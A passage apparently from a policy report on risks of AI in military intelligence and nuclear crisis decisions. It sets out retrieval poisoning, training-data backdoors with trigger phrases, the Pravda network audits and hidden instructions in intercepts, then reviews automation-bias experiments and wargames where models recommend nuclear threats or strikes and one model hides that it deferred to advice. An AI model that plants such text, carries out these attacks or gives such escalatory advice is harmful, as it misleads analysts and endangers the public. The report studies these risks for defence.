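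Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, met these two conditions with separate parts of each text. One part resembled the question they expected, and the other supported the answer they wanted. When they added five such texts for each question to a store of millions, the model gave their chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. The size of the store gave little protection because the model received only the documents that the search returned. If the search returns five documents and the adversary wrote all five, the model receives no contrary evidence.

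The experiment is old, and newer models may be more likely to discount documents that agree too neatly. It also used short questions with a single answer, and the attackers knew the questions in advance. That advance knowledge may not be a serious limitation in a crisis, because any intelligence service could guess that American officers would ask where a certain missile brigade was and whether it had left its garrison.

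To use this method, the adversary has to get documents into the store, which would be easy if the store collects news and social media automatically and very hard if it contains only finished intelligence. As with the outdated record of the Minab school, a test for hallucination would miss the problem. The planted documents are more visible than a hidden instruction in one respect, because a reader can open them by following the citations. But they would look like ordinary reports, so the reader would need some other reason to doubt them.

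### Crafted material in training data

Companies train language models largely on text from the public web, to which anyone can add. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of malicious samples an attacker needs to add to the training text stays roughly the same for larger models. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker had to control a certain share of the text, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more of it. Souly and Rando's team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

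The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine a model's behaviour. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each began with a normal passage, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. If the attack worked, the model gained a backdoor, a hidden response to the trigger. It wrote normally until the phrase appeared, and then produced gibberish.

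One hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough for models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. Earlier research had assumed that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the training text, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents.

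Further tests suggest that the finding extends beyond gibberish. Souly and colleagues taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the training data. The same was true when they used a later stage of training to make models comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

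An adversary might want a backdoor that makes a model describe a particular brigade's movements as an exercise. The experiment does not establish that 250 documents would be enough for this. A nonsense trigger appears nowhere else in the training text, so no other document contradicts what the model learns about it, whereas a false claim about a real subject competes with every true document about that subject. Souly and colleagues did not settle whether more complex behaviour needs more poison. They also did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the switch to German. Their largest model was also small compared with those armed forces now buy.

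If the attack worked, it would be very hard to detect. No suspicious document would be among the sources, and the model would behave normally in ordinary tests because they would not contain the trigger. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a report for an Israeli security think tank, warns that such manipulation could lie dormant until a crisis activates it. In exchange for this stealth, the adversary would give up control. It would have to plant the text long before the crisis, without knowing which company would collect it, whether a filter would remove it, or which model the other side would be using by then.

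### Audits of the Pravda network

The Pravda network is the best-known real campaign that may have targeted AI systems. Its roughly 150 websites republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers but publish millions of articles a year, so some researchers suspect the articles are meant for the software that collects text for chatbots.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33 per cent of their answers, debunked it in 48 per cent and gave no useful answer in the rest. NewsGuard worded some questions neutrally, but in others it treated the story as true or openly asked for propaganda, so an ordinary user should expect a rate below 33 per cent.

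Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reported a much lower figure later that year in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They questioned four chatbots and found that 5 per cent of the answers repeated Russian disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning. The chatbots mostly referred to these sites when reliable outlets had written little on the subject. The team concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information and showed little sign of having been successfully manipulated.

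This explanation is more convincing for everyday questions, and somewhat reassuring about them. Russia cannot easily drown out the world's press on a subject that everyone covers. But reliable outlets publish almost nothing about where one missile brigade is on a given morning. If 40 websites reported that the brigade had left for an exercise, they might make up most of the public record. A model that treated them as 40 independent sources would be misled by circular reporting.

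Neither audit can distinguish well between planted training text and planted search results, since a chatbot may use both. Both audits date from 2025, and the chatbots have changed since. Hershkovitz adds a route that these audits would not detect, in which the network's claims enter editions of Wikipedia and reach models from that more respected source.

### What AI adds to ordinary deception

Intelligence services deceived one another long before anyone could inject instructions into an AI model. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main invasion would come at Calais. A staged radio message or a fabricated photograph of launchers on a road could fool an analyst as easily as it could fool a model, so it would be wrong to count such deceptions as failures of AI.

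One way to tell ordinary deception from an attack on the model is to ask whether an expert who read the original would also be deceived. A staged radio message would deceive the expert, but a hidden instruction would not, because the expert would either miss it or recognise it as an attack. Planted news articles fall in between, because an expert might dismiss each one at a glance, while a model that counts them as separate sources might not. Hershkovitz describes the same difference from the user's side. Propaganda has to reach and persuade its target, whereas someone who relies on a poisoned system may never see the manipulated text.

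AI also makes deception cheaper. Dummy tanks needed factories and crews, and driving a real missile brigade around to mislead satellite surveillance uses fuel. Text costs almost nothing to produce, and a language model can write thousands of variants of a false story in any language. Gray Swan's prize money came to less than five dollars per successful attack, although the contestants also gave their time. However, experienced analysts put less trust in evidence that anyone could have fabricated, provided the summary includes what kind of evidence it was.

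One hidden instruction could also mislead every office that uses the same model. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that carried over to 21 of their 41 scenarios and to models from several developers. A forgery that fools one human analyst may not fool another, because analysts differ in what they notice.

The greatest change may be in how well an adversary can tailor a deception to its target. In 1944 the Allies could not test different stories on the German analysts until they found one that worked. An adversary today can buy access to many of the commercial models on which military tools rely and test deceptions on them. The purchased version would lack the agency's own instructions and filters, so success in these tests would not guarantee success in use, but they would be a much better guide than guesswork.

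AI could also help the defenders. A model can compare thousands of articles and find that they are all based on a single one, which few analysts would have time to do. But someone has to assign it that task before the summary goes out.

### The argument that classified networks are closed

A common reply is that the important tools run on classified networks with no connection to the public internet, so an adversary can't edit the documents there, talk to the model or see what it writes. *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications*, a survey by Yorkman and Reith from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, likewise recommends that the Pentagon develop its models in isolated environments and admit only verified data.

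The reply is partly right. Isolation stops a manipulated model from sending secrets to a server abroad, one of the worst outcomes the tests measure. It also deprives the adversary of feedback. Contestants in Gray Swan's arena could watch an attempt fail and adjust the next one, but an adversary who plants text for a classified system may never learn whether anyone read it. A success rate within 15 attempts therefore overstates how often an adversary would succeed in 15 attempts without feedback.

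But intelligence agencies collect what other people write and deliberately bring it onto their closed networks, which keep out outside people and connections but not text. An analyst studying a missile brigade needs foreign news, social media posts, intercepted emails and perhaps files from a captured computer. The adversary writes some of these and can write to the people who write others. The false report on the Chinese ship came from a chatbot that combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence, so a model was already processing outside text in secret work.

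An adversary that suspects a channel is compromised can use it to deliver whatever it likes, so intercepts are not necessarily safer than web pages, even though the adversary does not normally intend Americans to read them. An email or an attachment can carry invisible text, just as a web page can. A spoken instruction would sound strange to a linguist, but a linguist may never hear it, because the National Security Agency uses software to translate and sort intercepts. A model might also give the content more weight than a newspaper article with the same claim because it came from a secret source.

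This would be risky for the adversary, because an analyst who found the hidden instruction would know that the channel was no longer secret and that somebody wanted to conceal something about that brigade. That discovery could be more useful to the Americans than the missing fact. A careful intelligence service might therefore save the method for a moment when a few hours of confusion would be enough, perhaps during a nuclear crisis.

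Isolation also comes too late to protect the original training data. Armed forces mostly adopt commercial models already trained on the public web instead of training large models from scratch, and the Pentagon wants new ones in use within 30 days of release. Yorkman and Reith's isolated environment could protect the additional military training that follows, but it could not remove an unnoticed backdoor already in the model. A closed network therefore makes some attacks harder and some consequences less serious, but it does not prevent the attack these summaries are most exposed to, a false or hostile sentence in the source material.

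No public case, including that of the ship report, appears to show that an adversary has poisoned a military intelligence summary. The lack of known cases is somewhat reassuring, given how many people now use these tools. But it is weaker evidence than a lack of reported bombings or power cuts would be, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary sentence. If an officer later found that the sentence was wrong, the obvious explanation would be that the model had hallucinated, and only someone who checked every document given to the model could find out otherwise.

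## Experiments on whether people catch the errors

An invented claim or a planted instruction does harm only if the summary's readers believe the result. Armed forces rely on those readers, and officials such as Ratcliffe and Neuman have said that humans will judge AI output. Yet *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* calls human oversight the most proposed and least evaluated part of responsible AI in its field. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on how people treat AI advice and recent studies of professionals who check AI-written text.

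### Over-reliance and undue distrust

Over-reliance means accepting a machine's output more readily than its accuracy warrants. Its best-studied form is automation bias, which can lead to errors of commission or omission. An officer makes an error of commission by trusting a summary and reporting that the missile brigade is dispersing, despite having a photograph of its parked launchers on the desk. If the officer never asks for the photograph because the summary doesn't mention it, the error is one of omission.

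Undue distrust, or algorithm aversion, means rejecting output that is more reliable than one's own judgement, and it can be just as deadly as undue trust. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

Researchers usually measure both faults by asking a question, giving advice, and then asking again. Someone who abandons a right answer after bad advice has relied on it too much, while someone who keeps a wrong answer after good advice may distrust the adviser. For written work, they plant errors in some drafts. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) counts accepting a faulty draft as over-reliance and needlessly doubting a sound one as under-reliance.

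Surveys of people's habits are easier to run than experiments but less informative. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,503 American adults, about three-quarters of those who answered the question said they checked AI output at least some of the time, but this does not show how often they find the mistakes. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments, sensibly treats scepticism, verification and reliance separately, since a person can doubt a chatbot and still use its answer unchecked.

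### Advice on identifying aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment in a national-security setting. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, whether aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Participants judged from features such as the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they made ten more identifications. In most of these, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then offered advice, which was wrong about half the time, and participants could change their answer.

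Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Knowledge of AI made a modest difference. After AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

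Some of the advice was right, however, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants also had good reason to listen to advice, because on average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely better than chance.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point, and compared the results with those of 702 young civilians from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where anyone who looked carefully could see the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of cases and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

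This is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain it, though they can't prove this. The cadets' greater skill at the task may also explain it, since they got 77 per cent of practice rounds right and the civilians got 52 per cent. The difference remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The cadets were also volunteers, and they took part three years after the civilians, when more people had used AI.

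Undue distrust looked far more common than over-reliance, at about 45 per cent in both groups, but this figure is probably too high. It counts everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, and the number of rounds in the calculation suggests that this includes people whose first answer was already right.

### A simulated nuclear warning

In 1983 Petrov dismissed a missile alarm that his system had rated at its "highest" confidence, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). For an undergraduate thesis project, *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put 113 people in a similar position to see whether they would do the same.

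The participants faced five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they read 25 warning indicators and had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean launch and decide whether to strike first. Two of the three groups also received a risk assessment, supposedly from a language model trained on military material, although Tao controlled its content. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI performed well every time for one of the two groups that received assessments, but for the other it once gave a plainly unreasonable warning in a low-risk crisis.

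In the fifth crisis the indicators gave little cause for alarm, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 per cent and recommended a pre-emptive strike. Among people who had only seen the AI perform well, 31.4 per cent launched nuclear weapons, compared with 8.8 per cent of those without an AI and 9.1 per cent of those who had seen it fail. Seeing one memorable failure apparently led people to read the indicators for themselves again.

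These percentages seem to correspond to 11 people out of 35, 3 out of 34 and 4 out of 44, so a few different decisions would have changed the result noticeably. About two-thirds of the participants said they had no relevant expertise. Tao also had no group that received the same warning from a human adviser, so the experiment can't separate trust in machines from trust in any adviser with a perfect record. Still, every participant could see all 25 indicators, while a president who receives a one-paragraph summary has much less to check it against.

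Tao also gave the crises to two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, running each ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the final crisis. With advice from the AI that had always performed well, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine launches, GPT-3.5 did not mention the advice and said that the indicators looked dangerous. If newer models behave similarly, an agency that asks a second model to review the first one's warning could mistake the second model's deference for independent confirmation.

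### Professionals who check text

Much of the evidence on text comes from medicine, where doctors now check and sign AI-drafted notes. Their checking helps. *For the record*, a review of research on software that writes up consultations, cites a study in which human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. A language model's errors may be harder to catch, because they usually read well, whereas speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context.

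*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a more relevant test, in which six doctors worked from a model's drafts. An audit of 50 drafts found one invented claim, a record of a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the doctors removed it, but the least experienced left it in. One false claim is far too few to establish a detection rate, but the result shows that even an expert with first-hand knowledge of the case can miss an error.

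The same audit found six omissions. When the doctors wrote notes on those cases by hand, they left out the same item 58 per cent of the time, so most of the missing details were probably minor. *For the record* warns that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing.

People vary widely in how much they check AI-written text. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors changed a median of 9 per cent of the words in AI-written notes and left 14.9 per cent of the notes unedited. One doctor changed 1.9 per cent of the words on average and another 69.3 per cent. Some of the unedited notes may have needed no changes. But if intelligence officers vary as much, whether a false sentence is caught may depend on who is on duty.

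Trials in medicine disagree about whether doctors defer to language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which doctors showed significant automation bias in their diagnostic reasoning, even when the model was wrong. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, found no systematic difference between notes written by doctors who had a chatbot's help and notes written by doctors who did not. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a false claim, because the trial compared whole sets of notes rather than true and false statements.

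Cybersecurity analysts do work that is closer to intelligence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a live security centre where an AI assistant drafts a verdict on each alert. In seven cases the assistant judged an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Six of these were judgement calls, but one was a clear error by the AI. The alert linked to a known piece of malware as background, and the assistant reported the malware as though it had been on the computer under investigation. Like the mistake about the fuel trucks in the Baltic summary, this error joined two true facts wrongly. The analyst caught it, but a count of disagreements can't include errors that the analysts accepted.

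Deliberate deception is probably harder to catch. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* cites a test in which ten expert reviewers judged fake reports on cyber threats genuine as often as real ones. The sample is tiny, but the result is unsurprising because the fakes were written to look right to experts.

### Citations, explanations and statements of confidence

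Citations should help, since they show the reader where to look. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *To Believe or Not To Believe* with 162 online workers, who each judged 15 AI-generated answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and the third saw an explanation written by a language model.

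The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but this hides a large difference in how they treated wrong answers. If *w* is the share of wrong answers that readers accepted, then

share of all answers accepted − share judged correctly = 0.3 × (2*w* − 1)

Irons and colleagues' averages therefore imply roughly the detection rates in the last column:

| Readers could open | Average time per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught |
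|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 71.5% | about 74% |
| Three retrieved passages | 33.0 seconds | 64.7% | about 81% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 86.5% | about 40% |

Readers given an explanation were the fastest and as confident as the others, but they missed more than half the errors. They also put more trust in the AI that had produced the answers. The experiment was somewhat biased against explanations, because Irons and colleagues had instructed the model to justify each answer, while the readers believed it was checking the answer independently. A model instructed to argue both sides might do less harm. But staff officers who ask a chatbot why its summary is right may be asking for the same kind of one-sided defence.

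Explanations did the most harm when the answers were lists or summaries, as most intelligence products are. On these answers, readers with the full article were significantly more accurate than readers with an explanation. They were also somewhat more accurate than readers with retrieved passages, but that difference could be due to chance. Readers can use retrieved passages to catch a sentence that a source contradicts, but probably not to discover a report that the summary ignored.

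Readers who are shown the right source passage still need to understand it. In *Where did you get that?* (2025), people compared AI summaries of cyber-threat reports with the source sentences that best matched each statement. Cybersecurity experts found both hallucinations in the summaries, and analysts with general knowledge found one. The experts also identified 17 statements that a matching source sentence contradicted, and the general analysts noticed seven of them. Similarly, a citation to a technical intercept may be of little use to a reader who can't interpret the intercept.

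Statements of confidence change how people treat advice, but not necessarily for the better. Horowitz and Kahn told some participants that their adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training", and others that testing was still in progress. The first description made people about 1.7 percentage points more likely to switch their answers after AI advice, and mattered mainly to those who already trusted AI. West Point cadets reacted more strongly, switching nearly twice as often when an adviser, human or AI, was described as well tested.

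Kahn and colleagues see this as good calibration, which it would be if the descriptions had been accurate. But the experiment assigned right and wrong advice independently of the description, so the adviser described as "well-tested" was no more reliable than the other. The same description attached to an untrustworthy summary would presumably make careful officers more likely to believe it.

These descriptions were about the adviser, whereas an intelligence report states how likely an event is and how confident the analyst is in that judgement. Professionals do sometimes correct wording about certainty. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 consultations and found that doctors revised drafts to fix factual discrepancies and to express how certain a diagnosis was. Unlike those doctors, who had seen the patients, a staff officer may have only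 the summary.

### Time pressure

None of these experiments isolates the effect of a deadline on someone reading a summary. Horowitz and Kahn came closest by giving participants either seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft. People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to follow AI advice in the seven-second rounds, but those rounds also had more obscured images, so the shorter time may not have been the cause. Identifying an aircraft in a few seconds is also very different from reading a report in ten minutes.

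Other studies show how long careful checking takes. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft, and each draft covered a single consultation rather than a crisis with dozens of sources. In the study by Irons and colleagues, readers took nearly twice as long with the full article as with the AI explanation. A hurried reader would naturally prefer the explanation, but readers missed the most errors when they used it.

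The most disturbing account from a real war is disputed. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, repeats testimony from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers that people sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a target from an AI system called Lavender, and confirmed only that the target was male, but notes that this testimony remains largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think early reports of such rushed decisions are probably wrong, and attribute the way Lavender worked to the confidence level commanders chose to accept. If they are right, training operators better would not have solved the problem, because the operators were following the rules.

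### Exercises with officials and experts

Exercises put people into a developing crisis, and some of the players have done similar work. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports on expert interviews and a tabletop exercise about AI in NC3 that the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, conducted for the US State Department. In the exercise, AI researchers and policy specialists played advisers to a national leader in a crisis among four fictional countries. AI gradually took on more of the work, from combining data to supporting decisions and targeting.

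The players trusted human sources more than AI ones. They worried that an adversary might have poisoned the data, especially when one system combined many sources, and asked whether they could go back to the last data they trusted. Some pointed out that leaders have learned how much to doubt a human source but not an algorithm, while others thought that people overestimate human intelligence. Policy specialists distrusted the systems but didn't know how to evaluate them. Still, the players were willing to leave the systems on during the crisis, partly to see how well they performed.

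That last choice may be the most realistic part of the exercise. A sceptical official who keeps an AI feed on the screen will still read it, and may find it hard to ignore. The exercise had no control group and gave no figures for the difference in trust. Wehsener and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend further study of the size of that difference. The exercise also took place before most officials had much experience with chatbots. Rautenbach calls the exercise useful but not an experimental wargame, which would run the same crisis many times with and without AI advice.

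Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer did run a wargame of that kind for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), although it was about cyberattacks instead of AI. They divided 580 players, many with government, military or industry experience, into 115 teams that each acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons. Some learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them. For other teams, both sides had the weapon, or neither did.

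No team used nuclear weapons in the first, milder crisis. In the second, after an invasion, 9 per cent of teams did, all of which had the cyber weapon. The rate was 21 per cent among teams that had the weapon and faced no threat to their own systems, and 11 per cent among teams whose opponents also had one. Teams that knew only that their own command system was vulnerable never launched, and many of their players said the vulnerability had made them more restrained. However, some vulnerable teams planned to let junior commanders or automatic systems launch if the leadership lost control.

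This suggests false confidence could be more dangerous than doubt. A summary that wrongly gives the location of every enemy launcher might encourage a leader much as the cyber weapon encouraged the players. But Schneider and colleagues told their players about the vulnerability, so the game tested responses to a known weakness, and a leader with a manipulated summary would not have that warning. The nuclear launches also came from at most about ten teams, which faced no live opponent and no consequences.

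### Why the results differ

People deferred to AI in Tao's experiment, mostly resisted it at West Point and distrusted it in the tabletop exercise. Expertise explains some of the difference. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones.

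The cadets were students, but they resisted wrong advice much better than these specialists. The most likely reason is that they could check the advice. Their guide showed what to look for, and the features were visible in the picture, while rating a mammogram requires judgement. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites research showing that people defer more as an AI's output becomes harder to verify. By that standard, a summary with its sources attached resembles the aircraft task, while one shown alone on a slide is harder to check than the mammogram rating because the reader can't see the sources.

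Better models will produce fewer errors, but readers may become less likely to catch those that remain. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, and Tao's most trusting group had seen four good assessments. The lowest error rate on Vectara's test in April 2025 was 0.7 per cent. At that rate, a reader would meet one faulty summary in about 140.

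The effect of higher stakes on how carefully people check is unknown. An official might check much more carefully when a mistake could start a war, or might rely on the machine because of stress and the volume of information. The doctors and security analysts had real patients and networks to protect, but no one in these studies faced consequences close to those of a nuclear decision.

The research also includes almost no intelligence officers. One exception, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), studied 32 professional analysts and found that a short course made them better at spotting AI-generated images, at least immediately afterwards. It did not test them on text, and the main national-security experiments asked people to judge a label or a risk score instead of a fluent report. In nearly all of this research, people also knew that the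 work came from a machine, whereas the first readers of the report on the Chinese ship apparently did not.

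## Simulated crises with language models

An officer who reads a chatbot's summary of a crisis can also ask it what to do. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) give the example of a staff officer at US European Command who feeds a model data on Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack. Researchers have tested such advice by putting models in simulated crises and recording which actions they choose or recommend.

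In these tests, the researchers write the account of the crisis and the model has to take it as true, so the tests do not measure how accurately it summarises. But models that summarise intelligence may also frame the options that reach a commander, and a model that readily suggests nuclear threats could do harm even if all its summaries were accurate. The tests also show how much a small change in the input, such as a small error in a summary, can change the advice.

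### The first wargames and a reply

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run a fictional country for 14 days. Every day each copy chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The instructions did not mention that this was a simulation. The researchers tested five models, starting from a peaceful situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each combination ten times.

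All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a clear de-escalation over the two weeks. The four models with the usual safety training rarely launched nuclear attacks. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never did, and for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 such attacks made up at most 0.21 per cent of actions. The share was about 7 per cent for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without that training, which once justified an attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it." Armed forces would be unlikely to deploy that version, and all five models are now more than three years old.

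The list of 27 actions may have influenced the results. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) therefore let models answer in their own words in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*. They described a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan to five models from 2023 and 2024 and asked each to advise the American president, collecting 20 answers to the same prompt in each simulation. The answers differed in substance as well as wording. GPT-4 advised the president in one answer to withdraw a damaged destroyer and send no more troops for now, and in another to spend $200 million on automated defences for the fleet and let sailors use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia vessels.

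Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. When Shrivastava and colleagues set it to zero and reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the answers still varied about as much as repeated answers to a single prompt at a temperature of 0.2. They measured this variation with BERTScore, which performed poorly at evaluating disaster reports, so the exact scores deserve little weight. But they also read the answers and found pairs with almost nothing in common. Two officers who describe the same crisis in different words may therefore get different advice, even from a model set to a temperature of zero.

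Elbaum and Panter replied that users can control escalation with simple changes. They rebuilt the game by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model from 2024 with little safety training. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 per cent. Asking the model to think about de-escalation before it acted cut the score by 57 per cent, and nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none. They concluded that calls to restrict these models in national security were premature.

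This finding is good evidence that language models are not warlike by nature, but it comes from one small model and ten games per setting, and every setting still produced some escalation. If fewer than 50 extra words can more than halve a model's escalation, a similar number might raise it, and an adversary could plant those words in a document.

### The same question five times

The largest test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), uses much newer models. Researchers from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 151 short scenarios. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the countries and adding sentences, then gave each model every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 responses. The models are now roughly 10 to 20 months old, and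 the test does not include the GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models.

Half of the scenarios are about escalation. In one, China has destroyed half of the American nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes during a war. The model has to choose between recommending no escalation, a conventional threat, a conventional attack, a nuclear threat or a nuclear attack. In Jensen and colleagues' worked example, Gemini recommended a nuclear threat on the grounds that anything weaker might fail to protect the remaining weapons.

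Across all the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or attack ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Almost all of these were threats. Nuclear attacks made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers, and Claude never recommended one. Gemini recommended not escalating more often than any other model (58 per cent of answers), but it also recommended nuclear attacks most often (1.9 per cent).

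All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, with a range from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. This is a demanding test, since a model that gave its usual answer 85 per cent of the time would pass it on only about 44 per cent of prompts. More worryingly, on 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. On 11 per cent, the recommendations included both a nuclear option and no escalation at all. An officer who asked once would see a single confident answer and no sign of this disagreement.

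Gemini was consistent but still launched nuclear attacks, so a consistent model is not necessarily cautious. Restraint in a crisis also does not predict a model's advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. Every model opposed building new nuclear arsenals in almost all of its answers.

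### Which country asks, and in what words

The models' advice depended heavily on which country they were advising. The table gives the percentage of escalation answers that recommended a nuclear threat or attack, according to Jensen and colleagues.

| Country advised | All models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 31% | 14% (Claude) | 55% (GLM) |
| Pakistan | 20% | 9% (ERNIE) | 35% (GLM) |
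| Russia | 17% | 11% (Llama) | 28% (GLM) |
| France | 17% | 9% (ERNIE) | 27% (GLM) |
| United Kingdom | 14% | 8% (ERNIE) | 22% (GLM) |
| China | 12% | 6% (ERNIE) | 20% (GLM) |
| India | 11% | 6% (ERNIE) | 16% (GLM) |
| Israel | 11% | 7% (Claude) | 18% (DeepSeek) |
| United States | 10% | 6% (Llama) | 13% (GLM) |

Some of these differences may be reasonable. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack, and in a follow-up test a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. But an analyst might also ask a model to predict what North Korea will do next. If the model's forecasts followed the same pattern as its advice, it could be more likely to describe an ambiguous movement of launchers as a nuclear threat in North Korea than elsewhere. The benchmark tested only advice, so this remains a guess.

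Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of alarming language. They added a sentence about a threat to the country's survival, usually presented as the view of analysts, and another that mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as an option. Together, the two sentences increased the rate of nuclear recommendations by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM. The rates for the other five models did not change significantly. When the second sentence mentioned a tactical strike instead, only DeepSeek's rate rose significantly.

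A careless summary could easily contain a sentence like the first one, so it is somewhat reassuring that most models barely reacted. However, the added sentences were opinions that left the facts of each scenario unchanged. A false report that a missile brigade has left its garrison would alter the facts the model is given. A good adviser should respond to such a report if it is true, and the model cannot independently check whether it is.

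### What Payne's 95 per cent counts

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models play against each other as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, all released in 2025, played 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The action could differ from the announced intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw a description of each action but not its place on Payne's numerical scale, which ends at 1,000.

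The most quoted number from this study is 95 per cent, or 20 of the 21 games, but Payne uses it for two different results. In 95 per cent of games, both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which starts with an announcement that nuclear weapons are "under consideration". The same share "saw tactical nuclear use", by which he means that at least one side reached 450 or more on the scale. The one game without tactical nuclear use must be GPT-5.2's game against itself, which lasted 40 turns without going beyond signalling.

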